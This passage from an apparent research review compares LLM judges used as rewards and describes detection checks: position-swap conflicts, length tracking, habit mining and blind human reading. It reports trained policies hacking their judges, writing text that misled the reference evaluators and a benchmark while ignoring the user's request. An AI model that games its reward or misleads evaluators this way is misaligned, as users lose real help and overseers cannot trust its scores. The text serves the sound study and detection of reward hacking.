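Liu and colleagues tested the combination directly. They used a reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, to label responses to general requests, and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the labels. They then used the judges to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the evaluator scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts, so the researchers could compare its scores with the training judge's.

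Most of the experiments used pointwise judges that score a response from 0 to 9. Policies trained with short-verdict judges of every size eventually got near-maximum scores from their own judge, while their scores from the reference evaluator collapsed. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent this. The Nanbeige team removed that penalty from its training, and this result suggests keeping it might not have prevented hacking. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria for each request slightly raised its agreement with the reference evaluator, but the policy still hacked it.

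The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges got much better scores from the reference evaluator. These scores rose along with the reward, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read about 100 responses from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to mislead the evaluator instead of doing what the user asked. They revised the evaluator's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the evaluator still gave the responses high scores.

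The researchers then trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with each of two pairwise 8B judges, one that reasons and one that gives only a verdict. The table summarises the results. Static agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100 for pointwise judges and the percentage of correct verdicts for pairwise judges, so the two aren't comparable.

| Judge used in training | Static agreement with the evaluator | What happened to the evaluator's scores |
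|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, short verdict, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Pointwise, short verdict with criteria, 14B | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Pointwise, reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose |
| Pointwise, reasoning, 8B, trained without imitation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Pairwise, short verdict, 8B | 90.0 | Collapsed |
| Pairwise, reasoning, 8B | 94.8 | Rose |

The policy learned to hack the short-verdict judge even though the judge compared responses in pairs. The experiment used only one policy and one size of judge, and its prompts covered general requests, not only fiction. The result is still strong evidence against a general claim that short-verdict pairwise models resist hacking.

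The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge also owed its high scores to misleading text, so those scores aren't good evidence that reasoning judges resist reward hacking. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard V2, where GPT-4.1 judged the responses, this policy scored 90.8, above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2. A developer who had looked only at the reward, the reference evaluator and a public benchmark would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

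### Why the two training experiments disagree

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite with stories. Policies trained with short-verdict judges lost an average of 60 Elo points after their peaks, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. In both experiments, the judges that most resembled the reference evaluator did best. The story experiment used a short-verdict evaluator. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning evaluator, and their successful judges had learned to imitate its chain of thought. If a judge and an evaluator share weaknesses, a policy that exploits the judge will also score well with the evaluator.

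Both experiments suggest that how a judge learns to reason may matter as much as whether it reasons. Raychev and colleagues trained their main reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and the policies trained against those judges got worse. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage, their policies also hacked the reasoning judges.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B reasoning judges to write at different lengths. The briefest judge led to more severe hacking than the middle one, and neither did as well on average as the longest. But a higher score from this evaluator may only mean that the policy became better at misleading it.

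The experiments also used different prompts and training algorithms, which could have affected the results.

### Pairwise rewards on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues tested pairwise judging on problems with known answers, so they could detect hacking without relying on another language model. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's agreement with the correct answers during training. In the standard version, the judge assessed one solution at a time. In the pairwise version, it compared two solutions, and the one it judged better earned 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers had hoped that comparison with a correct solution would make the judge less likely to be fooled by an incorrect one.

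The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster. According to the paper, pairwise training taught the policy the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended on more than correctness.

One possible reason is that in many pairs, both solutions are right or both are wrong. The policy initially got roughly 65% of its answers right. If two solutions were independent, they would match in correctness in 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs. Solutions to the same problem match more often than that, because some problems are easier than others. A pointwise judge can give two wrong solutions the same low reward, but a pairwise judge has to reward one of them, so its choice depends on something else, such as confident wording.

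This test was preliminary. The researchers gave both versions the same number of judgements, but they didn't set aside problems for validation or examine the solutions in detail. The judge was also a prompted general-purpose model, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on preferences would behave.

The result applies only partly to fiction. A preference for elegant wording is an error if it makes the judge choose the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but wording is part of what the judge is supposed to evaluate in a story. However, when a group of stories differs little in quality, a pairwise judge still has to prefer one on some basis, and the policy can learn to produce whatever feature decides the choice.

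### Checks a training team can run

The simplest check is to show the judge each pair in both orders throughout training and count how often the two verdicts conflict. A rising rate means more verdicts depend on position, perhaps because the stories have become very similar or unlike anything in the judge's training data. This matters especially if the policy's text always appears in the same position, as in Lei and colleagues' design. The check won't catch a judge that always favours a bad feature, such as a closing moral, because its verdicts will agree in both orders.

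The team can detect that kind of preference by recording the average length of responses and of any notes about their own quality, then comparing both with the starting model's. The figures from Jia and colleagues show how large the difference can be. If either length rises, the team can delete the suspect passage from a sample of responses and have the judge repeat the comparisons. A large fall in the win probability shows that the judge was rewarding the passage, though people still have to decide whether it deserved the reward. This test takes little compute with a short-verdict model and partly makes up for the lack of written reasons.

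Such counts cover only the patterns someone has thought to look for. To find others, Baldo and colleagues had a large language model read 32 responses every five training steps and describe suspicious habits that appeared on at least two prompts. A smaller model then checked every response for those habits, and the response lost half a point for each one found. The story-writing policy finished at 60.5 on EQ-Bench with these penalties and 54.8 without them. The penalties need to start early, before every response in a group shows the habit, because GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels any penalty the whole group shares.

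Detecting repeated openings requires comparing replies to different prompts. The team can have each snapshot of the policy answer the same few hundred unseen prompts, then count the most common first lines and unusual words. In an experiment on mental-health counselling, Baldo and colleagues found that the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The team should check the policy's chain of thought in the same way, even if the judge doesn't read it. In the story experiment, the share of chains of thought that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum that supplied the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%.

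Retraining the judge on the flaws that these checks reveal may not be enough. For the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that taught their reward model to reject the known habits. Its static accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited it mostly through new habits.

A judge from another model family can show whether the gains depend on one family's preferences. It should compare new responses with those of the starting policy, with each pair presented in both orders. In the counselling experiment, judges from three developers, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all gave lower scores late in training than at the peak, which makes the decline more credible. Agreement between judges is less reassuring when scores rise. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the misleading responses worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are OpenAI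 models.

Human readers can catch text that misleads every automated judge. They should compare responses from the starting policy and several later snapshots without knowing which is which. They should also read several stories from one snapshot in a row, since a repeated opening is easy to miss in a single pair. Small samples reveal only large differences. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, readers preferred the pairwise-trained policy in 61% of the pairs they didn't rate equal. A team would need about 160 verdicts, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 61% from an even split. If ties were as common as in that comparison, readers would have to judge almost 600 pairs.
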